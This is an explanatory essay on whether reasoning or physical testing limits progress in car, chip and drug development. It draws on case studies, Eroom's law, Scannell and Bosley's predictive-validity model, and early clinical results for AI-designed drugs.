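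Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School described in 2001 how BMW used computer simulation to improve protection in side impacts. A small team simulated 91 crashes and then crashed two physical prototypes to check the results. By the team's measure, the design became about 30% safer. The two physical crashes cost more than all 91 simulated ones.

The simulations also corrected a mistake about the pillar between the front and back doors. It had folded near the bottom in earlier crashes, so the engineers assumed they should strengthen it there. The simulation showed that a stronger base would make the pillar buckle higher up, nearer the passenger's chest and head. Weakening the base worked better. The engineers knew the physics and had seen the wrecked cars, but they had still guessed wrong. Their computer model got the right answer by working through thousands of interactions that nobody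 could follow in their head.

BMW's result concerns one part of one car. Even with simulation, regulators and safety raters still crash real cars. Car makers developed new models faster in the 1990s, but they were also reorganising their engineering teams, which had a large effect on engineer-hours per car.

### Chips that engineers test before they exist

Chip designers have gone further than either industry in replacing physical tests. A trial chip takes months to manufacture, can cost millions of dollars and is hard to repair, so engineers simulate the circuits, signal timing and often the software before they order the first one. Chip design is still difficult, which suggests that physical tests are not the only serious limit on engineering.

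As simulation replaced physical tests, the work of designing chips grew. In the late 1990s SEMATECH, an American industry consortium, estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58% a year, while the number an engineer could design in a month was growing by 21%. Over ten years, those rates would multiply the transistors on a chip by 97 and an engineer's monthly output by 6.7, so a company designing every transistor from scratch would need about 14 times as many engineers. The difference between the two rates became known as the design productivity gap. Companies limited it mainly by reusing blocks of circuitry and filling more of the chip with memory, which has a repetitive layout.

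Much of the effort in chip design goes into looking for errors. A circuit with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no simulation can try them all. Engineers have to choose which cases to test and work out what the right answer would be for each. In industry surveys by the Wilson Research Group, the share of projects whose chip worked well enough to go into production at the first attempt fell from 32% in 2020 to 14% in 2024.

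The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that designing an advanced chip cost about $50 million for the 28-nanometre generation of the early 2010s and about $540 million for the 5-nanometre generation of 2020. Many engineers think the second figure is too high. The increase is also partly due to the newer chips having many times more transistors, and the design cost per transistor may well have fallen.

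Chip design is the best example here of human thought limiting progress. Once engineers had moved nearly all of their testing onto computers, their own time became scarce because they used simulation to attempt much more complicated chips. They could have finished the older designs with far fewer people.

### Simulators that learn from simulations

Engineers now use machine learning to make simulation faster. They run a conventional simulation program on many designs and train a neural network to predict its results. The network can then estimate the flow around a new shape in seconds, because it doesn't solve the equations of fluid flow. DrivAerNet++ (2024), a public dataset for training such networks, contains simulated airflow for 8,000 car designs. By 2026, Ansys, Siemens, Nvidia and several smaller companies were selling or distributing tools for building these networks.

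Published claims about the speed of neural networks often rest on weak comparisons. In 2024, McGreivy and Hakim reviewed research on fluids and related problems and found that, of 76 papers claiming to beat a standard method, 60 had compared the network with a weak version of that method, such as a slow program or one set to needless precision. Networks may also fail on shapes unlike those they learned from, which seriously limits their use in designing new kinds of aircraft.

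Faster simulation would add little for ordinary cruise wings, since Boeing already tests so few of them. It could matter more for the enormous tables of flight data. At one second per point, a learned simulator would produce Kraft's 2.5 million points in 29 days. Ball's 2003 slides set a more ambitious goal of computing the airflow live while a pilot flies a simulator. That needs 50 solutions a second, but one solution took ten hours, so the programs had to become 1.8 million times faster. Aerospace America reports progress in 2025 towards running conventional airflow programs directly inside simulated flights of launch vehicles, which might save years of work on such tables.

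However fast it runs, a network trained on simulations that mispredict separated airflow will reproduce their errors. Better training data would require more wind-tunnel tests or simulations that need much more computing. Conventional programs are getting better at predicting separated airflow. According to Aerospace America, several now give similar values for the maximum lift of a standard test wing with its flaps out, and comparisons with experiments showed how important it was to model the wind tunnel itself.

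Engineers still test new kinds of wing in wind tunnels. Warwick and Norris, in *Wind Tunnel Tests Advance Alternative For Fuel-Efficient Narrowbody*, report that NASA and Boeing have completed five rounds of tests for an airliner with such a wing. Before an aircraft maker can replace in-flight measurements of loads with a learned simulator, it will have to show the regulator that the simulator is reliable, most directly by comparing its predictions with measurements from real flights.

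## Comparisons of development projects

Boeing changed its suppliers, materials, methods and wind-tunnel testing at the same time, so researchers can't isolate the effect of any one change from the history of its airliners. They can get closer by comparing projects with similar aims that different teams ran in different ways, as they have for cars, computer chips and drug manufacturing. The car projects differed mainly in organisation, the chip projects in how much another test cost, and the drug projects in how much theory the engineers could use.

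### Twenty-nine new cars

In the 1980s a team at Harvard Business School collected data on 29 new models from 20 car companies in Japan, the United States and Europe. *Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (Clark, Chew and Fujimoto, 1987) measures the engineering hours spent on each model and its lead time, from the first work on the concept to the car's launch. The team needed a common definition of lead time because companies' own figures are not comparable. A General Motors spokesman said in WardsAuto's *Detroit Faster on Its Feet* that "everybody measures it differently".

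| Average per project | Japan | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| Hours by the company's own engineers | 1.2 million | 3.5 million | 3.6 million |
| Estimated hours for the whole car | 2.7 million | 4.9 million | 6.4 million |
| Lead time | 43 months | 62 months | 63 months |

The hours of the companies' own engineers exaggerate the Japanese advantage, because Japanese companies left more of the engineering to suppliers. Clark and his co-authors therefore estimated the share of the work that each company's own team did as

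1 - b(C + S(1 - C)).

Here b is the share of engineering that concerns particular parts, C is the share of parts reused from other cars, and S is the suppliers' share of the engineering on new parts. Typical Japanese values were about 0.9, 0.18 and 0.51, which give 0.46. The whole car therefore took a little over twice the hours the company recorded. After this adjustment, American companies used 1.8 times as many hours as Japanese ones, and European companies 2.4 times as many.

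Some of the remaining gap came from differences between the cars, since three of the Japanese models were tiny and sold mostly in Japan. Among cars with the same size class, price and number of body styles, Western companies still used about 2.6 million more hours than Japanese companies, or roughly twice as many. Similar adjustments reduced the Japanese lead in development time from 20 months to about 12.5.

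Clark and colleagues found no sign that Japanese companies used computers more, and Japanese cars were at least as reliable as Western ones. They attribute much of the remaining gap to organisation. One example is the making of dies, the heavy steel tools that press body panels into shape. Dies were on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when a project finishes. Western companies waited until the first prototype was finished to design the dies, and until the last prototype was finished to cut them. Japanese companies started both jobs earlier.

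An early start is risky because a change to a panel can spoil a die that is already cut. Japanese engineers reduced the risk by giving the die designers preliminary drawings and talking to them constantly. Design changes accounted for 10% to 20% of the cost of Japanese dies and 30% to 50% of the cost of American ones. American companies also overlapped many stages of their projects, but they communicated mostly through large formal meetings. Half of their projects finished late, compared with a sixth of the Japanese ones.

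Overlapping the stages of a project saves time even if each stage takes as long as before. In the 100-week project used earlier to illustrate Amdahl's law, thinking, testing and building happened one after another. If building could begin 15 weeks before testing ended, the project would take 85 weeks.

Western companies do not seem to have been short of engineers. Among the 22 projects with figures, the Japanese ones averaged 485 engineers and the Western ones about 900. Projects with more engineers took longer, even among cars of similar size and price, although companies may have put more people on projects that were difficult in other ways. F. M. Scherer, an economist whose comments appear with the paper, suggests that when engineers are plentiful, they find work to do whether or not it is needed. He cites an earlier study of products that a large and a small firm had developed independently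 at almost the same time. The large firm spent three to eight times as much on essentially the same product.

The car study's evidence is limited because it covers only six American projects and the companies chose which projects to submit, usually ones they thought successful. John Meyer, another commentator, pointed out that American companies had started the 1970s with heavy rear-wheel-drive cars and so had more to change. That may explain part of the American gap, but it hardly explains the European one, since European companies had made small cars for decades.

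Better evidence came when Western companies changed their methods. *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry*, a follow-up from 1995, found that they had closed much of the gap with Japanese companies, and attributes this to changes in how they used suppliers, overlapped stages and managed projects. Because these companies were still Western, national differences in education or culture can't fully explain the original gap.

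### More simulation and as many prototypes

Takahiro Fujimoto began a third round of the research in 1998 with Stefan Thomke, who also studied BMW's crash simulations. The three rounds covered 72 projects from 1980 to 1999. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools* reports that the Japanese advantage grew again in the late 1990s, although Western companies had more advanced design software and more detailed crash simulations.

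Clark's team had compared when companies built prototypes, but the later data also covered how many they built. Western companies built at least as many physical cars per project as Japanese ones, and the number did not fall significantly as simulation spread. Some engineers built extra cars to check the simulations. They had good reason in some areas, but Thomke thinks they wasted a lot of money in crash testing. Stricter safety rules may also have increased the number of prototypes, in which case simulation could have prevented a larger rise.

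Some Japanese companies ran their first crash simulations within months of starting to lay out the car, months earlier than Western companies did. The early models were probably crude, but they made different groups of engineers deal with each other's problems while the design was still easy to change. Western companies also relied more on software specialists, who knew less about the car as a whole. Competition may have mattered too, since record profits in the 1990s had eased the pressure on Western companies.

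More computing alone therefore did not make car development faster. This result applies to 1990s software, which needed people to set up each calculation and pass on the results. It might not apply to a system that could also coordinate the work.

### Chips that engineers can change at their desks

If tests hold back a project, making them cheaper should save effort. Thomke (1998), in *Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products*, tested this by comparing two kinds of chip that can do similar jobs. An application-specific chip has its circuits fixed at the factory, so correcting a mistake means ordering new chips and waiting for them. Designers can load a new circuit into a programmable chip themselves, so another trial costs little.

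Thomke did a field study at a Massachusetts company and then surveyed hundreds of designers across the United States. Projects with fixed chips took 2.2 times as many person-months as similar projects with programmable ones. He attributes just over 43% of the difference to how the designers experimented. If a programmable-chip project took 10 person-months and a fixed-chip project took 22, about 5 of the 12 extra person-months would be due to experimentation, and the rest to other differences between the two technologies.

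Designers of either kind of chip can also test a circuit in simulation before they try a real one. INFORMS's *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor* (1998) summarises Thomke's advice on when to stop simulating. Simulation is good at finding errors while there are many, because it shows the designer exactly what went wrong. As errors become rarer, each week of simulation finds fewer, and at some point testing a real chip would find them faster.

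An invented example shows how the speed of testing affects how long a designer should simulate first. Suppose a design has 64 errors and each week of simulation finds half of those that remain, so it finds 32 in the first week, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If tests on a programmable chip would find 6 errors a week, the designer should switch to them after three weeks. If fixed chips take so long to arrive that tests on them would find only 1.5 errors a week, the designer should switch after five.

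Some of the designers Thomke studied switched from simulation to prototypes too early because the time allotted to simulation had run out. Rivalry between simulation and prototype teams caused other mistakes. Management caused the resulting delays, as it did in the car projects.

In the chip projects, engineers who could cheaply try again relied on tests instead of checking everything beforehand. Fixed chips required more thinking and simulation because a mistake would be expensive. Much faster thinking would therefore reduce this extra effort, but it would not shorten the wait for the factory to make the chips.

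Companies chose the chips themselves, and they tend to pick fixed chips for products that they will make in large numbers or that need high performance. Those products may be harder to design. Thomke compared similar projects to limit this problem, but a questionnaire study can't remove it entirely.

### Laboratory work on drug manufacturing

Once chemists have found a drug, engineers have to work out how to manufacture it. They can do most of their experiments in a laboratory, or move to the factory early and solve the problems there. Pisano (1994), in *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, compared 23 such projects to see when laboratory work saves time.

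Some of the drugs were conventional chemicals, and the others came from biotechnology, which typically uses living cells to make proteins. Among the chemical drugs, projects that put more emphasis on laboratory experiments developed a process faster, but more laboratory work did not seem to shorten development for the biotechnology drugs.

Pisano's explanation is that chemical engineers knew the theory and practice of their processes well, while biotechnology was still more of an art. A chemist who understands how heat and mixing affect a reaction can use a result from a flask to predict what will happen in a large vessel. Living cells are more sensitive to their surroundings, and in the early 1990s engineers often could not tell which differences between flask and factory would matter. Using laboratory work to predict how a process will run in a factory is a form of learning before doing,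 which Pisano returned to in *Learning-before-doing in the development of new process technology* (1996).

The comparison suggests that theory is useful partly because engineers can use it to judge which small tests to trust. It does not compare thought with testing, because the laboratory experiments were physical tests too. Theory is also not the only way to find a reliable small test, since Mittasch's 2-gram catalyst samples at BASF gave reliable results with very little theory behind them.

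Pisano compared 23 projects in two groups, so he could easily have missed a moderate benefit in biotechnology. Companies may also have done more laboratory work on the proteins that were hardest to make, which would hide the time that work saved. The result for chemical drugs is less open to this objection. Difficult projects would normally take both more laboratory work and more time, but he found that projects with more laboratory work took less time.

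### Why computers improved faster than schools

In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002), Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia University, offers a general explanation for differences like the one between chemical drugs and biotechnology. He asks why people have become much better at computing and at treating some diseases, but not obviously better at educating children or managing companies. Financial incentives explain part of the difference, since drug companies expect little profit from treating tropical diseases. But anyone who found a much better way to manage a company could make a fortune, and few seem to have done so.

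Nelson thinks the main reason is the strength of the applied science behind each activity. Science shows inventors which approaches are promising, so they waste less time on dead ends. It also lets them test an idea quickly and cheaply away from where people will use it, for example in a pilot plant. His earlier study with Edward Wolff found that technology advanced faster in industries whose research drew on stronger sciences.

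Testing a technology away from its place of use works only if researchers can separate it from its surroundings, laboratory results predict what happens outside, and other people can reproduce the technology exactly. Electronic circuits meet these conditions well, because a circuit that works on a bench will usually work in an office, and a factory can make a million copies.

Teaching meets these conditions poorly. Researchers can rarely describe a teaching method precisely enough for another teacher to reproduce it. A method's results also depend on the other children in the class and on each child's home life, and its lasting effects may take years to appear. Methods that work in experimental schools have often failed elsewhere. Large statistical studies have found that pupils do better with trained and experienced teachers, but they give little guidance on what those teachers should do.

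More basic science does not necessarily help. Brain researchers get precise results by controlling their experiments closely, but this makes the conditions very different from those in a noisy classroom. Findings from classrooms are more relevant but less precise. Nelson cites a 1999 report that advised teachers to take account of what pupils already believe. This is sensible, but too general to show a teacher what to do in a particular lesson.

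Nelson's comparison is less rigorous than the studies of projects. He chose the fields himself and had no common measure of progress. It is hard to say, for example, how much better a school of 2002 was than one of 1902. But his account fits Pisano's results and explains why good thinking might save many tests in one field and few in another.

### Strong science and easy experiments

Nelson himself raises the most serious difficulty with this account, that easy experiments may produce strong science. Electrical and chemical engineering developed alongside their industries, and researchers built much of the theory in both fields by varying the technology and measuring the results. If so, a field with quick, reliable experiments will have both good theory and fast progress, even if the theory contributes little to the progress.

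Medicine has sometimes progressed with little theory. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind tried several treatments on sailors with scurvy and found that citrus fruit worked, long before anyone knew about vitamins. Citrus juice is easy to describe and hard to take wrongly, so other ships could copy the treatment. *How Medical Know-how Progresses* (Nelson, 2007) adds that surgeons learned to replace cloudy lenses in the eye with plastic ones without much new understanding of the eye.

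The same paper describes the opposite case. In 2007, scientists knew that a genetic defect causes cystic fibrosis by upsetting the balance of salt in the body's cells, but they still could not use that knowledge to cure it. A drug combination that acts on the defect in most patients arrived only in 2019, thirty years after researchers identified the gene.

Pisano's data can't separate the effect of theory from that of easy experiments either. Biotechnology had less theory than chemistry, but its experiments were probably also slower and harder to repeat. Astronomy is some evidence that a field can develop strong theory without experiments, since astronomers can't experiment on stars. But they can observe stars very precisely, and much of their theory comes from physicists who do experiments.

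If experiments come first, people who want faster progress might do better to make experiments in a field easier than to add theory. Nelson gives manufacturing as an example. Managers divided factory work into standard steps and gave many of them to machines, which engineers could vary and measure. Teaching by computer might similarly make schooling easier to test, but he doubts how far it can go, because people value the differences between children and would not want schools to suppress them.

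Thought remains just as important, but it is most useful for designing better tests and more standard processes. The Wright brothers, for example, were better off building a wind tunnel than trying to work out the theory of wings.

### Faults that appear only in use

Nelson says that even where science is strong, some learning has to happen in use. He relies on Walter Vincenti, the historian of the propeller tests, who argued that engineers almost always go somewhat beyond what they can calculate or reliably test in advance. They find out whether the new design is better than the old one when people use it.

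Many of the examples again come from medicine. Companies do most of their work on a new drug in laboratories, but they still have to try it on patients, and doctors sometimes discover valuable new uses after it is on sale. Stents, the small tubes that hold clogged arteries open, improved through repeated rounds of use and redesign. Surgeons may practise a new operation on animals, but they learn most of it on people. Nelson argues that formal trials cannot replace all this learning, partly because surgeons may have changed an operation before a trial of it ends.

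Learning in use can produce steady progress even where science is weak, if people can see which variations work and copy them. Progress is slow when they can't do this. In 2002, Nelson gave the example of breast cancer, where doctors had disagreed for decades about which treatments worked best because the evidence was seldom conclusive.

How much thinking can help a project therefore depends on how well people can model the field with equations, a computer or a small physical test. In the 100-week project, good thinking might halve the testing if laboratory results hold in the factory, as they did for Pisano's chemical drugs. If they do not, it will save little testing until somebody finds a test that predicts factory results.

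## Drug discovery after testing became far cheaper

Drug companies have made their laboratory tests far cheaper and faster since the mid-twentieth century, so their industry is the nearest thing to a large trial of raising test throughput. Over roughly the same period, from 1950 to 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly 100-fold. If a shortage of tests had been the main limit on drug research, that cost should have fallen sharply.

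### Cheaper tests and dearer drugs

A modern drug project usually begins with a target, typically a protein that seems to contribute to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, adjust its structure, and test it in cells and animals. If it still looks promising, the company tests it in people in three phases of clinical trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) summarises the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) description of these phases. Phase I checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III compares it with the alternatives in 300 to 3,000.

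Most of the technical gains concern the work before the trials. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, list several.

| Activity | Improvement by 2016 |
|---|---|
| Drug-like molecules made per chemist per year | About 800 times more, gained in the 1980s and 1990s |
| Cost of testing a collection of compounds on a protein | Down tenfold since the mid-1990s |
| Speed of DNA sequencing | Over a billion times faster than in the 1970s |
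| Labour to work out a protein's shape with X-rays | At least 1,000 times less than 50 years earlier |

The first gain came from combinatorial chemistry, a way of making large families of related molecules quickly. The second came from high-throughput screening, in which machines test huge numbers of compounds, often by measuring how well each binds to the target.

Over the same decades, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, or fell about 100-fold over sixty years. In 2012, Jack Scannell, a drug-industry analyst, named this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

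Most of the cost of a new drug comes from other drugs that failed. The review *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* reports that only about 7.9% of the candidates that enter Phase I reach the market, so a company pays for trials of nearly 13 candidates for each one approved. Cheaper screening saves little of that money unless it also produces candidates that fail less often. Scannell and Bosley report that candidates had instead become more likely to fail in trials than those of the 1970s.

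The cost rose 100-fold after laboratory tests became so much cheaper, so it is unlikely that a shortage of tests was the main limit on drug research. The cost might have risen even further without the new machines, but there is no comparable drug industry that did without them to check this against.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

A short calculation shows why a large increase in testing may achieve so little. Suppose a company tests N candidates and picks the one with the highest score. Let Y be a candidate's test score and R its real quality in patients, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Let r be the correlation between the two, which is the test's predictive validity. If scores and quality both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, then

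R = rY + noise,

where the noise has nothing to do with the score and averages zero. The expected quality of the chosen candidate is therefore

r × (expected maximum of N normal draws).

The maximum rises very slowly as N grows.

| Candidates tested | Expected top score | Expected quality if r = 0.4 | Expected quality if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
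| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 1.75 | 2.19 |

A company that tests 10,000 candidates using a test with r = 0.4 can expect its winner to be 1.54 standard deviations above average. A company with a slightly better test, with r = 0.5, can expect 1.62 from only 1,000 candidates. The first company would need to test about 23,000 candidates to match that.

Extra tests also help less when the test is poor, because the formula multiplies any rise in the top score by r. At r = 0, the company would do no better than picking a molecule at random, however many it tested.

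### Scannell and Bosley's model

Scannell and Bosley built a fuller version of this calculation. A company usually takes forward every candidate that scores above some threshold, so they asked what share of those candidates would succeed. They assumed that few of the very many possible candidates would work in people, and that companies have tests whose scores correlate to different degrees with real success. Their main results used normal distributions. Other distributions often, but not always, gave similar results.

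Suppose one candidate in a hundred would succeed, and the company takes forward the top-scoring thousandth. With a correlation r of 0.4, about 14% of the chosen candidates would succeed. Testing ten times as many candidates and keeping only the top ten-thousandth raises the share to about 21%. Increasing r to 0.5 without testing more candidates raises it from 14% to about 23%. Scannell and Bosley find that a change of 0.1 in the correlation outweighs a tenfold change in throughput over much of the range they examined, and that it can sometimes offset a 100-fold change.

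Companies normally use several tests in a row, but several mediocre tests work less well than one good one. In one of the paper's examples, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Two successive tests at 0.7 need 33 candidates and three at 0.6 need 70, and the candidates they pass are still worse on average. Tests combine better when they are wrong for different reasons. Adding a test can lower the success rate if its results mostly repeat those of the previous test and correlate poorly with results in patients.

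Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, treated everything a company does before Phase I as one large test. They estimated that raising that test's correlation with clinical outcomes by 0.1 could be worth tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate that enters trials, about as much as doubling the profit on every drug the company eventually sells.

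The model applies best to the early stages, where fewer than about one candidate in ten would succeed. It shows that a small fall in predictive validity could have cancelled an enormous gain in throughput, but not that such a fall happened. Nobody has measured such a fall, partly because companies give patients only the candidates that scored well and never learn whether the rejected ones would have worked. Even if every candidate were tested in patients, researchers would need hundreds of them to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence.

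### Old tests that worked

The evidence that tests got worse is therefore historical. Around 1930, researchers looked for antibacterial drugs by giving a few hundred compounds to living animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested about ten million compounds on isolated bacterial targets. Scannell and colleagues report that the older searches were more productive. This is possible under the formula. With invented correlations of 0.8 for the animal test and 0.4 for the later one, the best of 300 compounds tested in animals would be about 2.3 standard deviations above average, and the best of ten million tested on isolated targets about 2.1. But researchers had already found many antibiotics by the 1990s, so there may also have been less left to find.

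Hepatitis C is a cleaner example because the test changed while the disease stayed the same. Companies could not practically develop drugs that attack the virus directly until researchers invented replicons, which made viral RNA copy itself reliably in cell cultures. Chemists could then screen compounds and improve them. High-throughput screening was no use until researchers had invented a good test.

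Some of the best old tests were slow. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Lubroth, Scannell describes how chemists in the early 1970s developed drugs that reduce stomach acid. They did some of the work in live animals, where they could measure the acid, the drug's movement through the body and its side effects all at once. Each round was expensive and covered very few compounds, but they learned a great deal from it. In the early years of target-based research, chemists instead looked first for compounds that bound strongly to the target, and often discovered too late that these had other serious faults.

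Researchers discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to patients and watching the effects, according to an article in Drug Target Review that Scannell co-wrote. In the 1950s they could do this after little animal testing. The results came quickly and had almost perfect predictive validity, but patients faced risks that nobody would accept today.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests fall out of use because they lead to successful drugs. Tests for stomach acid led to safe, effective drugs, which later became cheap, so companies had little reason to look for more. Researchers moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which they had no good test, and kept using bad tests because these had not led to cures that would end the search. The average quality of the tests in use could then fall even though no individual test got worse. Scannell used to run a consultancy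 on the validity of disease models, so he had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the mathematics behind it is standard.

### Other reasons for the rise in cost

Scannell's 2012 paper on Eroom's law proposed four causes for the rising cost of developing drugs, only one of which was overconfidence in molecular biology and mass screening. Whatever the causes were, they must have been large and grown steadily for sixty years.

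Stricter regulation is the most familiar explanation. The United States tightened its rules in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, and regulators have rarely relaxed a requirement since. A long series of small additions might produce a steady rise over six decades, though a single law could not. As the rules and ethical standards became stricter, researchers also had to rely on animals and cells for longer before trying compounds on people. Because this affected the quality of early tests, the effect of regulation is hard to separate from that of predictive validity.

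A new drug also has to be better than the ones doctors already use, most of which become cheap when their patents expire. Scannell calls this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because it is like requiring every new song to compete with a free Beatles catalogue that nobody tires of. In his model with Bosley, better existing drugs raise the standard for success, so fewer candidates meet it. This explanation fits the steady trend well because the stock of existing drugs only grows, but it doesn't explain why drugs keep failing for diseases that still have no good treatment.

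Wasteful spending probably contributed to the rising cost per drug, since companies could afford it. Drug research earned unusually high returns from the 1960s, or earlier, until about 2000. The returns then fell, and about ten years later the cost per drug stopped rising, as expected if tighter budgets had forced companies to cut waste. The timing is only weak evidence, because the science was changing too.

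Another common explanation is that earlier researchers took the "low-hanging fruit", the drugs that were easiest to find. Scannell and Bosley object that hindsight makes old discoveries look easier than they were, and that people who give this explanation seldom say what made those drugs easy to find. If the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that finding them costs more, the argument is circular. The same objection applies to some accounts of falling research productivity across the whole economy. Scannell and Bosley's own theory is a version of the low-hanging fruit argument, in which the low-hanging fruit are the diseases with good tests. Its advantage is that researchers can, at least in principle, judge a test before they know how much a project will cost.

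Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed to the 100-fold rise in cost. Four causes that each tripled the cost would together raise it 81-fold, so there need not have been a dominant one.

### Why better tests are scarce

Companies might neglect better tests despite their value. Scannell told Lubroth that he had never met anyone in the industry who preferred a bad test, but that most people did not realise how much a slightly better one was worth. Companies can easily count throughput and report it to managers, but they can only make an educated guess at predictive validity.

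Staff also have a reason not to admit that the standard test for their disease is poor, because their project may lose its funding. A company that spends heavily on a better test may lose most of the benefit when it publishes its first trial results, because competitors can then copy the target without paying for the test. University researchers gain little from the long, dull work of checking whether a mouse with a version of a disease responds to known drugs as patients do.

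Scannell and colleagues recommend more of that checking, even if it can only reduce the uncertainty. They suggest breaking the question of how good a test is into smaller ones, having a suitable mix of experts answer them, and looking for signs of bias. Much of this work is reasoning, but it has to be checked against results from patients. Pisano found something similar in drug manufacturing, where laboratory work saved time only if engineers understood how its results would carry over to the factory.

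### Trials in patients

Even with a perfect laboratory test, companies would still have to spend time showing regulators that a drug works in people. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development, out of 10 to 15 years for the whole process. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years in the three clinical phases and a cost of $671 million, including failures and the cost of capital.

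The trials themselves seem to take up only part of that time. The FDA gives typical lengths of several months for Phase I, up to two years for Phase II and one to four years for Phase III, which add up to less than seven years even at the top of each range. Repeated trials, planning and gaps between phases presumably take up the rest.

Part of the delay comes from human biology. Doctors have to treat patients and wait to see whether the treatment works, which can take years in a slow disease. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, points out that no amount of computing can make a disease of the nervous system progress faster to show sooner whether a drug worked.

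Recruiting patients also takes time. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, a recent Phase II trial of rentosertib, a drug for a rare scarring lung disease, enrolled 71 patients at 21 Chinese hospitals and clinics, an average of between three and four per site. The company had to arrange each site separately. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), the investor Bijan Salehizadeh said he expected AI to help with statistics and documents for regulators, but not with opening hundreds of sites and enrolling their patients.

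Researchers can sometimes shorten a trial by measuring an early sign of improvement, such as a substance in the blood, instead of waiting for the patient to recover or die. Shaywitz, who worked on such signs at the drug company Merck, recalls that the company needed a lot of evidence before it would stop a project because of one. Regulators demand still more before they accept one as proof that a drug works. An early sign is itself a test, and although researchers can find a good candidate by reasoning, they can establish its predictive validity only by following many patients until the final outcome. The first trials that use it therefore have to run to the end.

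Better laboratory tests would therefore reduce the cost of trials more than their length. If the share of Phase I candidates that reach the market doubled from 7.9% to 15.8%, a company would need to start trials of about six candidates for each success instead of nearly 13. Each successful drug would still spend years in trials. Szalay, writing for the OECD, similarly expects AI to make drugs fail less often in trials, but not to remove the need for them.

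### Costs since 2010

The cost per drug stopped rising around 2010. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs approved per billion dollars has "bumped around flat" since then. If the old trend had continued, a new drug in 2026 would cost more than three times as much as in 2010.

A well-known figure from 2014 puts the average cost of developing a drug at $2.6 billion, while a later analysis of spending between 2000 and 2018 puts it at $879 million. The two studies used different data and methods, so the difference between them is not evidence that the cost fell.

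Scannell and Bosley think better tests helped to stop the decline. Companies turned to rare diseases and types of cancer with a simple genetic cause, which researchers can reproduce more accurately in the laboratory, and used genetic tests to find the patients most likely to respond. This supports their theory, although over the same period companies also became stricter about abandoning weak projects.

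Cheaper testing did not make drug companies much more profitable. Scannell thinks their research has probably earned less than its cost of capital in recent years, apart from a recent rise in returns due mainly to the new weight-loss drugs.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI has already made some early research much faster. In January 2020 DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Its developers said the exploratory research took less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. They abandoned the drug two years later, as IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) recounts. If it had succeeded after the median 8.3 years in trials, saving three and a half years of research would have made research and trials together about 1.4 times as fast.

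Success rates matter more than this saving. The most widely cited figures come from a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues, who looked at drugs from more than 100 companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts.

| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded, to 2023 | Usual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40% to 65% |
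| II | 4 of 10 (40%) | About 40% |

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI seems good at designing such molecules. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on whether the researchers understood the disease. By this account, AI has improved the design of molecules but has not yet helped researchers choose what to treat and how.

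The samples are too small to establish this. With four successes out of ten, the true Phase II success rate could lie between 12% and 74%. The Phase I advantage is also uncertain. The FDA says about 70% of drugs normally pass that phase, and a true rate of 70% could produce 21 successes out of 24 by chance. Companies that use AI have also mostly worked on well-understood targets and familiar kinds of molecule, which are less likely to cause safety problems whoever designs them.

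A newer count by Haque and Sai-Palm, in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, covers 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered trials. IntuitionLabs reports that 60 of them had completed Phase I and 8 had completed Phase II. These figures are not success rates, because many of the drugs are too recent to have got further.

Individual results are mixed. An AI-selected drug for the nerve disease ALS failed in an early trial, where a blood marker of nerve damage rose instead of falling. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment proved safe but did not relieve itching or inflammation. Schrödinger, which designs drugs by computer, stopped a cancer drug after two patients died from the treatment, so drugs designed this way can still be unsafe.

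Rentosertib has done better. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target as well as to design the molecule, and reports that the two steps took less than 18 months in total. In the 12-week Phase II trial, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres with the drug and fell by an average of 20 millilitres with a placebo. This is encouraging, but the trial had 71 patients, too few to establish whether the drug works. Insilico has registered a Phase III trial with about 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment, due to begin at the end of August 2026. Even if every patient enrolled on the first day, treatment would last until the end of August 2027.

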